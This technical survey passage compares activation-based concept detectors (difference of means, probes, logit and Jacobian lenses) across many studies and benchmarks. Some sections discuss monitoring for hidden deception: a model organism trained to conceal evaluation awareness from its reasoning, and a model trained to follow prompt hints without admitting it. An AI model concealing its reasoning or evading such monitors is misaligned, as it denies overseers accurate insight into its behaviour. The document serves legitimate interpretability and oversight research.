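Real activations can have this structure. *MAST* (2026), a method for steering models that process both images and text, builds on the finding that examples of one task fall into separate clusters with different directions. It replaces each task's mean with five *medoids*, real examples near the centers of their clusters, and steers each query with the three that suit it best. Most of the medoids' directions differ greatly from the task's overall mean. This evidence comes from steering, but a detector that used the same mean would have the same difficulty.

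Centroids can also make two concepts look more alike than they are. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a study of removing concepts from image generators, the concept "castle" had six neighbours when measured by the distance between centroids. But the estimated overlap was only 0.27 when the researchers checked whether individual activations lay close to a neighbour's. They still defend the centroid as a stable summary when there are few examples and many dimensions.

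Some concepts may need more than one direction even without obvious clusters. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained nonlinear detectors that can extract several directions at each layer. They trained some of them to recognise hallucinations (false statements by a model) in answers to questions, then tested them on hallucinations in general. Using one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the nonlinear detector reached an F1 score of 0.669 on general hallucinations, and linear regression reached 0.617. On question answering, linear regression was slightly ahead, at 0.922 against 0.917. The gain from extra flexibility was modest here, and the comparison didn't include a difference of means.

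### Why averages do well with few examples

A difference of means has no settings to tune and doesn't depend on a random seed. It also can't be adjusted to fit one odd example, because each of the n examples in a class has a weight of only 1/n in the class average. A trained classifier's direction, by contrast, depends largely on the few examples near its boundary.

In language models, as in the image probes described earlier, class averages tend to give steadier directions than classifier weights do. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits a dataset into halves by topic, computes a direction from each half and measures the cosine between them. For English text and last-token activations in the smaller of two models, the cosine was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for logistic-regression weights. In Hausa the figures were 0.708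 and 0.298. In Yoruba both were close to zero, so averaging doesn't help when the data contain almost no stable direction. The researchers used only one strength of regularization, the penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small, and another might have made the classifier steadier.

With very few examples, the choice may hardly matter. In the image experiments of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the classifier and difference-of-means vectors were nearly identical with 10 training examples but differed with 50. This is probably because a handful of points in a space with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart. None is much closer to the boundary than the others, so the classifier gives them roughly equal weight, as an average does. With more examples, it can give more weight to the informative ones.

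*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers with concepts such as "yellow beak". It computes each concept vector as a difference of centroids (class averages), because earlier work found this more robust to perturbations than a support vector machine. The negatives are image regions that show other concepts, which are closer to the positives than random photographs would be. One of the paper's two checks on a vector measures its average cosine similarity to new examples of the concept. This check uses only positives, so it can't reveal false positives.

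### A direction that shows the concept and a direction that detects it

Brain imaging researchers distinguish a *pattern*, the direction in which activations move when the concept appears, from a *filter*, the set of weights that best predicts the concept from the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction to concept vectors in *Navigating Neural Space*. They find the pattern by regressing each number in the activation on the concept label and collecting the slopes. With a yes-or-no label, this gives the difference of means, which they call a Pattern-CAV.

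The difference of means and the direction a classifier learns differ when something unrelated to the concept affects several features at once. Suppose the concept raises feature A by 2, while text length shifts features A and B by the same amount, with a variance of 4. Each feature also has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The difference of means uses only A, and its false positive and false negative rates are both 31%. The classifier learns to subtract nearly all of B from A, which cancels most of the effect of length and lowers both rates to 8%.

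The subtraction works only while B keeps measuring length. If texts from a new source have B values 2 lower for some other reason, the classifier flags 90% of the inputs without the concept. The difference of means doesn't use B, so its false-positive rate stays at 31%. Both detectors do poorly here, but only the classifier does much worse than its builder expected.

Pahde and colleagues tested real networks by adding artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They ran each image with and without the addition and took the change in activation as the true concept direction. On three datasets, at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's weights were. But the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept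 from images without it.

A pattern also helped more than a classifier when the researchers retrained VGG16 to ignore the timestamp. The share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp region fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, and to between 0.54 and 0.60 with four kinds of classifier. In two other networks, all the methods gave nearly the same result on this measure. These experiments test how well each method represents a concept despite distracting signals. Pahde and colleagues say that classifiers may be better for deciding whether a concept is present.

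*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a family of methods with one adjustable parameter, in which the two directions correspond to different settings. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, results improved steadily as the researchers moved from the filter towards the pattern. They were also trying to specify a concept, so the result is more direct evidence for using the pattern to specify concepts than for using it to raise alarms.

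### When to correct for variance

Pahde and colleagues consider it an advantage that a pattern follows changes in scale. If one feature's values become 1,000 times larger, the true concept direction and the difference of means both stretch along that feature, while a classifier's weight on it shrinks. The classifier's behavior is better for detection, because the smaller weight times the larger value leaves the score unchanged. With the difference of means, the weight and the value both grow 1,000-fold, so the feature contributes a million times as much to the score as before.

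Language models often have a few numbers in their activations that are much larger than the rest. Suppose one has a standard deviation of 1,000 and is unrelated to the concept. With 200 examples per class, its averages for the two classes will typically differ by about 100 by chance, which far outweighs a difference of 2 that the concept causes in another number.

This problem arose in *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of how language models rate their own states. Its probes compare a model's answers to the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts. The researchers divide the difference of means by the variance, one coordinate at a time. Without this division, a single coordinate made the separation between the two sets of answers collapse or change sign over whole ranges of layers.

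Dividing by each coordinate's own variance is a partial form of the inverse-covariance correction. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, it requires estimating 4,096 variances, while the full correction requires estimating about 8.4 million distinct entries of Σ. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse unless the builder regularizes it. It will also contain many accidental correlations, which then affect the detector's weights.

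*How well do truth probes generalise?* reports a drawback of LDA that fits this account. It compares eight ways of building probes for true and false answers in Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets and 400 training questions for each probe. LDA did better than the difference of means on new questions from the training dataset but worse on the other datasets. The probe that generalised best was a difference of means, which on average recovered 92.8% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on each dataset. In a comment on the post, a researcher who had run similar experiments reports the same pattern for LDA. The experiments mostly compared the scores of alternative answers to the same question, so they provide little evidence about how well the probes work with a fixed threshold.

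### AxBench and its negatives

The largest direct comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors for 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by working the concept into its answers to instructions. The negatives were Gemma's own answers to a general mix of instructions about text, code and mathematics. Every concept shared the same negatives, so they are random negatives.

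The test sets also contained hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. A classifier trained on word counts served as a baseline. The table shows averages over the four layers, with the F1 averages calculated from the values Wu and colleagues report for each layer. In the last column, about 1% of the examples are positives.

| Method | AUROC | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive |
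|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| First principal component of the positives | 0.652 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The first three methods don't differ significantly in AUROC. The difference of means scored higher than the linear probe at layer 20 of the larger model (0.955 vs. 0.933) and lower at layer 31 (0.921 vs. 0.942). With few positives, the difference of means had a higher F1 score than the probe at all four layers. Wu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize F1 on the test data, so a deployed detector would probably do worse.

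A baseline that uses word counts comes close to the best methods in AUROC, which suggests that much of the task is easy to solve from vocabulary. Wu and colleagues say this baseline exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. One obvious bias in the training data is the writer's style, which both averaging and training would pick up.

The linear probe may also have been at a disadvantage because its formula has no constant b. Its boundary between the classes therefore had to pass through the origin, although the activations lie far from the origin.

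The two methods were nearly equal at detection but very different at steering, where the difference of means scored 0.239 and the linear probe 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. The distinction between patterns and filters predicts this result.

AxBench therefore shows that averaging can match a linear classifier when the training negatives are random. It doesn't test training with hard negatives or with a mixture of random and hard negatives, which is where the two-axis example gives the classifier an advantage.

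### Comparisons from 2026

*MAxBench* (2026) later confirmed the near-tie in easy conditions, using a different score based on counts outside the training distribution. On the original AxBench concepts, the difference of means beat the linear probe on all four models, but only by 0.03 to 0.14 points, while scores varied by at least 0.23 between data splits.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a logistic regression with a difference of means on medical questions, using the same training data, layer and held-out facts. Their AUROCs were close in most styles of writing. On text written like clinical notes, the difference of means had a higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.070 on average. This agrees with the results on truth probes, where the simpler direction held up better on unfamiliar data.

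Henry found the opposite ranking on his 17 concepts. LDA and logistic regression beat the difference of means by 0.002 in AUROC on the easy cases, but by 0.117 on the hard ones. The difference of means failed mostly on deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. Examples of such concepts may form several clusters, or differ from the negatives in ways that an average hides.

Label quality could also explain the result, because Henry's raters often rejected the negatives for some concepts, including "deception" and "causation". If the faulty pairs share a regular feature, the classifiers may be better at exploiting it. Testing both methods on pairs the raters approved would show how much of the 0.117 remains.

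## Detectors that read activations through the model's vocabulary

Unlike the probes and class averages described so far, a lens needs no labelled examples, because a language model already contains a direction for every token it can write. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which has one row of weights per token. A lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. If "weapon" scores high, the activation may contain something about weapons, even if the model never writes the word.

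Some projects, such as HatCat, call small trained classifiers "lenses", but those are probes in the sense used here and depend on their negatives.

### Three maps to the vocabulary

The *logit lens* treats an intermediate activation h as if it came from the last layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. Softmax turns each token's score z into a probability proportional to e^z. The logit lens can work only if the earlier layer represents things in much the same way as the last layer.

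The *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix A and a vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)).

Researchers fit A and b on ordinary text so that the result approximates the model's final output. This requires no labeled data, because the model's own output is the target.

The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, takes its matrix from calculus. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which give the change in each output number per unit of a tiny change in each input number. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give the matrix for one layer as

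J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t),

where t is the position of the token whose activation the lens reads, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over many texts. The lens is then

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh)).

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens.

For a single token, a lens is close to a linear probe. Apart from the rescaling, the Jacobian lens scores a token with unembedding row w as w·(Jh), which equals (Jᵀw)·h. This is the dot product from the first section, with Jᵀw as the weights. The lens gets these weights from how activations affect the model's tendency to output the token, instead of learning them from positive and negative examples as a trained probe does.

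### From word scores to an alarm

Turning a lens into a detector requires choosing tokens that stand for the concept and a rule for when the detector fires. The rule can use a token's rank among all tokens, its probability, or its margin over chosen comparison tokens.

Suppose "weapon" scores 6 and "medicine" scores 4 in each of two texts. One other token scores 7 in the first text, and twelve do in the second. All remaining tokens score too low to matter.

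| Reading for "weapon" | One stronger rival | Twelve stronger rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 13 |
| Probability | 26% | 3% |
| Margin over "medicine" | 2 | 2 |

A detector that fires when "weapon" is in the top ten flags only the first text, although the word's raw score is the same in both. A margin rule treats the texts alike, but its result depends entirely on which comparison word is chosen. None of these rules needs negative examples for training. The competing tokens and the cutoff determine what counts as too little evidence, as negative examples otherwise would.

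For single words, the margin uses the direction Jᵀ(w_weapon − w_medicine). This resembles a difference of means, with one word in place of each class average. Comparing "weapon" with "medicine" rather than with "cake" is like using a matched negative instead of a random one.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) built a margin detector for Minerva-7B, a 32-layer Italian language model. In one prompt, a user says that 1 + 3 makes five and asks the model to confirm it. The detector takes the highest score among words such as "right" and "true", subtracts the highest score among words such as "wrong" and "no", and averages the result over a band of layers. It then subtracts the same quantity for a control prompt in which the user says that 1 + 3 makes four.

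The control prompt serves as a matched negative, although nothing is trained. Davide and Collovà treated differences of less than 1.0 as no difference, a cutoff they chose using 18 of the 124 labelled pairs they later classified. They acknowledge that this makes the classifications partly circular. The average margins don't depend on the cutoff, and they differed reliably between risky and control prompts in two of twelve risk categories after correction for multiple comparisons.

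### Concepts a lens can miss

A lens has directions only for tokens, and many concepts, such as "asks for help making a pathogen", have no token of their own. Someone building a detector could use "virus", "pathogen" and "weapon" instead, but these words describe the topic rather than the request. The detector would then have the same weakness as a probe trained on random negatives, and might flag a virology lecture.

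These detectors may be unable to read even a concept with a one-word name if the model splits that word into several tokens. Davide and Collovà excluded 15 of the 160 items in their factual benchmark because the true or the false answer took more than one token. As they point out, this filter favours names common enough to have their own token, so the remaining items are easier than the real cases they are meant to represent.

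Models also differ in which concepts have a single token. Qwen models have single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". In a preliminary replication of the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, those tokens appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that could still have been prose. An English-only vocabulary might have no single token for the same internal state.

A lens can also miss a concept at layers where its map is inaccurate. Yan and colleagues measured the Jacobian lens's error on Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks at layers closer to the output. They attribute the errors at early layers to the many non-linear steps that a single matrix has to approximate. In Minerva, the Jacobian and logit lenses often disagreed in the first third of the network, and neither was clearly better. For all these reasons, a low score for "weapon" is weak evidence that the activation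 contains nothing about weapons.

### Common causes of false alarms

Frequent tokens tend to score high whatever the text is about. If a builder's list for "refusal" includes "no", that token may reach the top ten in texts where nobody refuses anything. Subtracting each token's average score on ordinary text would reduce these false positives, but it would also make the detector depend on random negatives again, as subtracting a background mean did for the centroid detectors.

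Associated words are harder to exclude. When a language model reads a name, it may retrieve much of its stored information about the person before it can determine which facts it will need. So the name "Oppenheimer" could make the detector output "bomb" in a biography about his childhood. In Minerva, Davide and Collovà found that the Jacobian lens output the names of competing painters early in the network when the question was about the Mona Lisa.

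A high score can also occur just because the model is about to output the word. For example, the token "weapons" should rank high just before the model writes it in "I can't help with weapons". A detector meant to find dangerous requests would then fire on a refusal, or on a harmless reply about weapons in a museum.

A monitor that uses a lens has many chances to raise a false alarm on each text. Suppose a word that is irrelevant to the text enters the top ten in 0.1% of readings, and the monitor checks 100 token positions at 11 layers, for 1,100 readings per text. If the readings were independent, the word would appear at least once in 1 − 0.999^1,100, or 67%, of texts. Neighbouring readings are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but monitoring a list of 20 words would raise it. The builder has to account for the total number of readings when setting the cutoff.

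### Why a regression can report concepts that aren't there yet

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both use a matrix to approximate the rest of the network, but they differ in how they treat concepts that only tend to occur alongside the ones the model will use. The tuned lens's matrix is fitted to predict outputs from activations, as in a regression, so it captures anything in the activation that helps the prediction, including these associated concepts.

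Let x be the strength of "basketball" in an intermediate activation and y the strength of "Chicago" in the final one. Suppose x is always either 0 or 2, and later layers set y to 1 when x is above 1 and to 0 otherwise. A regression fits the line y = x/2 perfectly, so it detects "Chicago" whenever "basketball" is present, even though the network only computes "Chicago" in later layers. The averaged Jacobian doesn't detect "Chicago", because a tiny change in x doesn't cross the threshold and the derivative of y is therefore zero at both values of x.

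The difference in this example depends on how x is distributed. Yan and colleagues show that if activations are normally distributed and the output is a smooth function of them, the averaged Jacobian equals the regression slope. With a normal distribution, some values of x would fall near the threshold, where y rises steeply, and those steep slopes would raise the average to the regression slope. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the normality assumption for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because transformer activations have heavy tails and the few very large entries mentioned earlier.

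Regression and the Jacobian can differ even when activations are normally distributed, because their equality also requires the output to depend on one activation alone. In a transformer, the output at one position also depends on the activations of other tokens, which the Jacobian holds fixed. Suppose the final "Chicago" value is copied from an earlier token, and that value has a correlation of 0.6 with "basketball" at the current token. If the two values have equal variance, regressing "Chicago" on "basketball" gives a slope of 0.6, but the Jacobian is zero because changing the current token's activation doesn't affect "Chicago".

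A tuned lens should therefore produce more false positives on associated concepts than the Jacobian lens, if the aim is to read what the activation contains now. The same reading could be correct as a forecast of what the model will have computed by its last layer. However, the Jacobian lens can also detect "Chicago" once the network has retrieved it and stored it in the activation. Davide and Collovà list a comparison with a tuned lens as future work, so their study can't show how large the difference is.

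### Which features the Jacobian lens favours

Averaging derivatives across texts keeps some features but removes those whose effects cancel out. For example, if strengthening a feature raises the score of "weapon" by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens can't detect this feature, even though it affects the score in every text.

Ostrow and colleagues turn this observation into a formula. For a direction v of length one, the size of the lens's response is

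‖Jv‖ = magnitude × agreement across positions × agreement across texts.

Magnitude is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. It is large for features that grow from layer to layer and continue to affect later tokens. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and fall when effects at different positions, or in different texts, point in different directions and cancel.

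The formula implies that the lens favours steady information, such as a document's topic, over information that changes from word to word, such as part of speech. It also favours features that do the same thing in every text. Ostrow and colleagues give the instruction "today is opposite day" as an example of context that changes how a model has to process everything else. This suggests that a lens would pick up the topic of weapons more easily than a distinction that depends on context, such as whether the speaker is quoting a request or making one, though none of these studies tested this.

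None of the three factors depends on how much a feature varies among inputs. A direction that the lens favours can account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variation in the activations. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the part of the activation the lens describes never made up more than 10% of the variance.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that learned to predict tokens generated by three hidden processes. The lens ranked the processes in the predicted order in every training run when they differed only in how long they persisted, and in nearly every run when they differed in how fast they changed from token to token. The results were noisier when a token's meaning depended on context. In those networks, agreement across texts for the least consistent process was much higher than the theory predicted. The tasks were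 simple by design, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for how the lens behaves in a large language model.

In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a small share of the position pairs in the average accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs link a token to the output at the same position or one close by, so the lens tends to show what the model will output next. Others involve a few special positions that affect, or are affected by, much of the text.

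They then rebuilt the lens from only the top 20% of pairs. Their score for how widely the expected concept appears in the top ten, across layers and positions, rose from 18.7 to 22.1. The score doesn't include how often absent concepts appear, so the change could also have increased false positives.

### A comparison with a linear probe in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà compared lenses and a probe on the same errors. They combined 25 facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood, for a total of 125 prompts. One was a question about the population of London, described as the capital of France. In 29 cases, the model answered as if the falsehood were true or gave another wrong answer. They then checked whether its activations still held the true answer, such as "Paris".

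They counted the true answer as present if its token reached the top ten in layers 19 to 29, a range they had estimated for this model. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about 64 other facts. Each prompt with a false premise was paired with a nearly identical prompt that used the correct name, so the negatives were closely matched.

| Detector | Errors in which it detected the truth | Difference from the Jacobian lens | Controls flagged |
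|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 of 29 | – | Not given |
| Logit lens | 21 of 29 | p = 0.125 | Not given |
| Probe, within the chosen layers | 14 of 29 | p = 0.013 | 5 of 20 |
| Probe, at its best layer | 18 of 29 | p = 0.118 | 4 of 20 |

The lens did significantly better than the probe only within the chosen layers, where the probe was weak. On held-out training facts, the probe was right 77% of the time at layer 10 and about 61% in the late band. When the probe could use layer 10, it detected 18 of the 29, and the remaining gap between it and the lens could be due to chance.

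The probe classified a premise as true or false without being given the right answer, whereas the researchers had to know that the answer was "Paris" before they could look for it with the lens. The lens is therefore useful for auditing a model on known facts, but operators can't use a score for "Paris" to detect a falsehood that nobody has identified.

#### The missing control figures

The controls were 20 prompts with true premises, all of which the model answered correctly. Davide and Collovà give no false-positive figure for either lens. They argue that a lens produces a rank, not a decision, but the count of 25 depends on a top-ten cutoff, which turns the rank into a decision.

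The existing controls wouldn't have helped much, because the true name often belongs in the answer or is already in the prompt, so finding it isn't an error. A better control would check how often a plausible wrong name, such as "Madrid", reaches the top ten when the question is about France. The lens could succeed at any of 11 layers, and if the top ten listed capitals in general, any one capital would be more likely to appear. Until someone measures this, the 25 of 29 result gives recall but no false-positive rate.

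The probe's false-positive rate and the lens's recall are both known only roughly. The probe raised 5 false alarms in 20 controls, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 47%, and the range for the lens's recall is 69% to 95%. Eighteen of the 29 errors came from a single way of introducing the falsehood, and all the prompts came from the same 25 facts and one model.

#### How the cutoff changes the result

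The lens's recall also depends on the cutoff. Among the 29 errors, the true answer was the top token in 5, in the top five tokens in 20, and in the top ten in 25. Extending the cutoff to the top 25 tokens added no further cases.

In the four cases that only the Jacobian lens detected, the true answer ranked 8th or 9th with that lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. With a cutoff of rank 25, both lenses would therefore have detected 25 cases. The Jacobian lens ranked the answers higher, but its lead of four cases results from the cutoff the researchers chose.

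The researchers also removed directions from the activations while the model was answering. In the 25 cases where the Jacobian lens had detected the truth, removing its direction for the *false* name led to 11 correct answers, while removing the probe's direction led to none. Removing the logit lens's direction worked about as well as removing the Jacobian lens's. These results suggest that word directions are closer than the probe's direction to what drives the answer. However, a direction that influences the output can still raise false alarms when used as a detector.

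### A test on unspoken evaluation awareness

A lens would be most valuable for detecting something that a model recognises but doesn't mention, such as that it is being tested. However, it is hard to know when a model has recognised a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to provide this label itself, by putting a section sign (§) in its answer when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. The model has also learned not to mention this in its reasoning.

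The researchers fitted their lens and probes on the original model, so these detectors couldn't learn what the sign meant. They tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. For the lens, they added up the probabilities of words related to evaluation, and in some versions subtracted a score for words related to deployment or for neutral words. They tried 22 versions of this calculation at 11 positions in the conversation.

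The best results came from the position just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUROC at that position for the word list from the work that introduced the lens, for the best of the 22 versions, and for the best of ten probes.

| Test data | Published word list | Best lens version | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
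| EvalAwareBench (requests with hints of a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers (requests with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The best lens version subtracts the score for deployment words from the score for evaluation words, and uses longer lists than some of the others. Its lead over the published list shows how much a lens detector can depend on the choice of words. But the versions differ in both the words and the subtraction, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

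The median of 0.717 is probably too high, because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best of 242 combinations of version and position. They also tested 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, choosing the best layer for each as they did for the probes. At the same position, the 95th percentile of these directions had a median AUROC of 0.692 across the four data sets, which is higher than the best real probe's score and not far below the best lens's. This baseline shows how high an irrelevant direction can score, though it isn't an exact match for the lens, which used a fixed range of layers.

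The BBH data set also had a shortcut. Its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A high score on BBH is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise evaluation awareness.

The label is imperfect. The section sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test item, but not where it had suspected the user of testing its behavior. Some of the detectors' apparent errors could therefore be cases in which the model recognised a test without writing the sign. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, and the near-chance results on Triggers support that conclusion. They report no error rates at a fixed threshold, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms a lens would raise in use.

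### A failed replication on GPT-2

It is also uncertain whether the Jacobian lens improves on the much simpler logit lens. A self-described beginner compared them on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) by checking how high each ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the experimenter reports that the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks there were nearly identical, at 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

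The Jacobian lens also lost at each of the next five tokens, even though its average includes later positions, which should give it an advantage on words further ahead. Increasing the number of text sequences used to fit it from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its average rank at early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but it still lost everywhere. As a basic check of the code, replacing J with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly.

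The experiment also showed how token frequency can distort rankings. GPT-2's last step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and this amount had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Both lenses used the same amounts, so frequency doesn't explain why one did better than the other. Removing these amounts made both lenses' ranks much worse, but the same lens still did better. At the first layer, the logit lens's typical rank for the right token went from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent success there came from favouring common tokens.

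Token frequency even produced a false success. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens scored best at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it had only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. A lens that predicts commas everywhere can score well on ranks because commas are often right, but it would be useless for detecting a concept.

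This replication is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens as a concept detector. It measured next-token prediction, not whether a lens finds a concept, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Both models are also tiny by current standards. The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the original findings, and in Minerva the Jacobian lens had a small lead that could be due to chance. The GPT-2 result is still a good reason to run the logit lens as a baseline, since it requires no fitting.

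### The dispute over false positives

In a public review that Anthropic requested, an outside researcher expected the Jacobian lens to miss some concepts and produce various false positives. He suspected that false positives would be common when monitoring for hidden deception. He reasoned that tokens match concepts only roughly and that averaging derivatives over general text gives noisy directions. He recommended using the lens to suggest explanations of a model's behavior, which other methods would then have to confirm, and asked for data on its reliability.

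A commenter replied with a preregistered test. He used a published Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model trained to follow hints in its prompts without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 (apparently an AUROC) on held-out data, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin he had set in advance, so he didn't claim that the lens beats reading the text.

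On controls, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The interval excludes 0.5, the usual value for chance, so the lens separated the two groups of controls slightly. The commenter nevertheless describes the score as chance and concludes that the lens didn't detect hidden behavior where there was none.

The controls' score of 0.591 is above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, possibly because of how he made them. He removed the hint from each prompt but kept the label from the hinted version. If the model follows hints mostly on hard questions, the prompts labelled "followed the hint" would be harder on average even without the hint, and a lens that reflects difficulty would score above 0.5. In that case, the questions alone can produce 0.591, and only the part of 0.746 above that can be due to the hidden behavior. He also reports 0.59 for a different control, in which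 he removed random stretches of text, so scores near 0.59 may be the practical floor for his setup.

The test doesn't refute the reviewer's expectation either, because an AUROC doesn't measure how often a lens would flag harmless conversations. The registered design and released code make the result more credible, but it comes from an unreviewed forum comment about one model trained for the purpose. To settle the dispute, someone would have to fix the words and the cutoff in advance, then count the alarms on a large sample of ordinary text, including text about related topics.

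## Tests of whether a probe detects its concept or something correlated with it

A probe can reach 74% accuracy on a concept without training on any examples of it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this with image probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse", in ResNet-50.

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly flags.
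3. Train a second probe with those 50 false positives as its positives and the original negatives as its negatives.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, 100 with a horse and 100 without.

On average, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the similarity was 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet" and 0.54 between those for "countertop" and "toilet".

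### What the overlap proves

The experiment shows that good accuracy on held-out images is weak evidence that a probe has learned its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues go further and conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious features, which they define as features that predict the concept without being causally necessary for it. The roads among the false positives for "car" fit this definition.

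The false positives for "dog" fit it less well, because they suggest that the probe responds to features of animals in general. Eyes and a snout are part of a dog's appearance, so the second probe can learn a good deal about dogs from 50 pictures of other animals. In that case the probe has learned a real part of the concept, but not enough to exclude horses.

The procedure itself also creates some of the similarity between the two probes. If the first probe measured only how dog-like an image is, its false positives would be the most dog-like images without dogs. A second probe trained to separate those images from ordinary negatives would learn the same direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions would then be close to 1, even though the first probe used no shortcut.

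Sharing the negatives also raises the cosine. When probes are computed as a difference of means, two directions that share only a small sample of negatives can have a cosine of up to about 0.5 from sampling noise alone. The probes here were logistic regressions, so that figure is only a guide, and noise can't explain the 74% accuracy on new images. But the cosine of 0.62 doesn't measure how much of a probe is spurious. The false positives are more useful, because a builder can use them to choose which negatives to collect next. The dispute matters less for a monitor, since flagging a horse as a dog is an error under either interpretation.

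Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to clean a probe by subtracting the part of its direction that it shares with the second probe. Images they generated to strongly activate the cleaned "car" direction contained much less road and vegetation. For "dog", the same subtraction might remove real animal features along with the spurious ones. A small step along the original "dog" directions raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes, so those directions did contain something specific to dogs.

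### Three measures for image probes

The images in these experiments came with object outlines, which let Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues separate the concept from its surroundings. They used the outlines to define two of their three measures of *concept alignment*, the degree to which a probe captures the intended concept.

*Hard accuracy* is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that lack the concept. A probe that recognises horses by the pasture around them should fail when the horse appears somewhere else.

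The *segmentation score* measures where in the image a probe finds its evidence. A linear probe's score is a sum, so one can split it into contributions φ from each position in the activation grid. The segmentation score is

sum of positive φ inside the outline / sum of all positive φ,

averaged over images. If the car contributes 2 to the score and the road contributes 6, the segmentation score is 0.25.

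*Augmentation robustness* measures how far a harmless change, such as flipping the image or adding noise, moves the activation along the probe's direction. With v as the direction, scaled to length one, and Δh as the change in the activation, it is

1 − average of |v·Δh| / ‖Δh‖.

The table gives results, averaged over five runs, for probes trained on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. A probe trained on object outlines learns to contribute positively inside the object and negatively outside it. A pooled probe uses the same weights at every position in the image.

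| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outline-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Average of the last two | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

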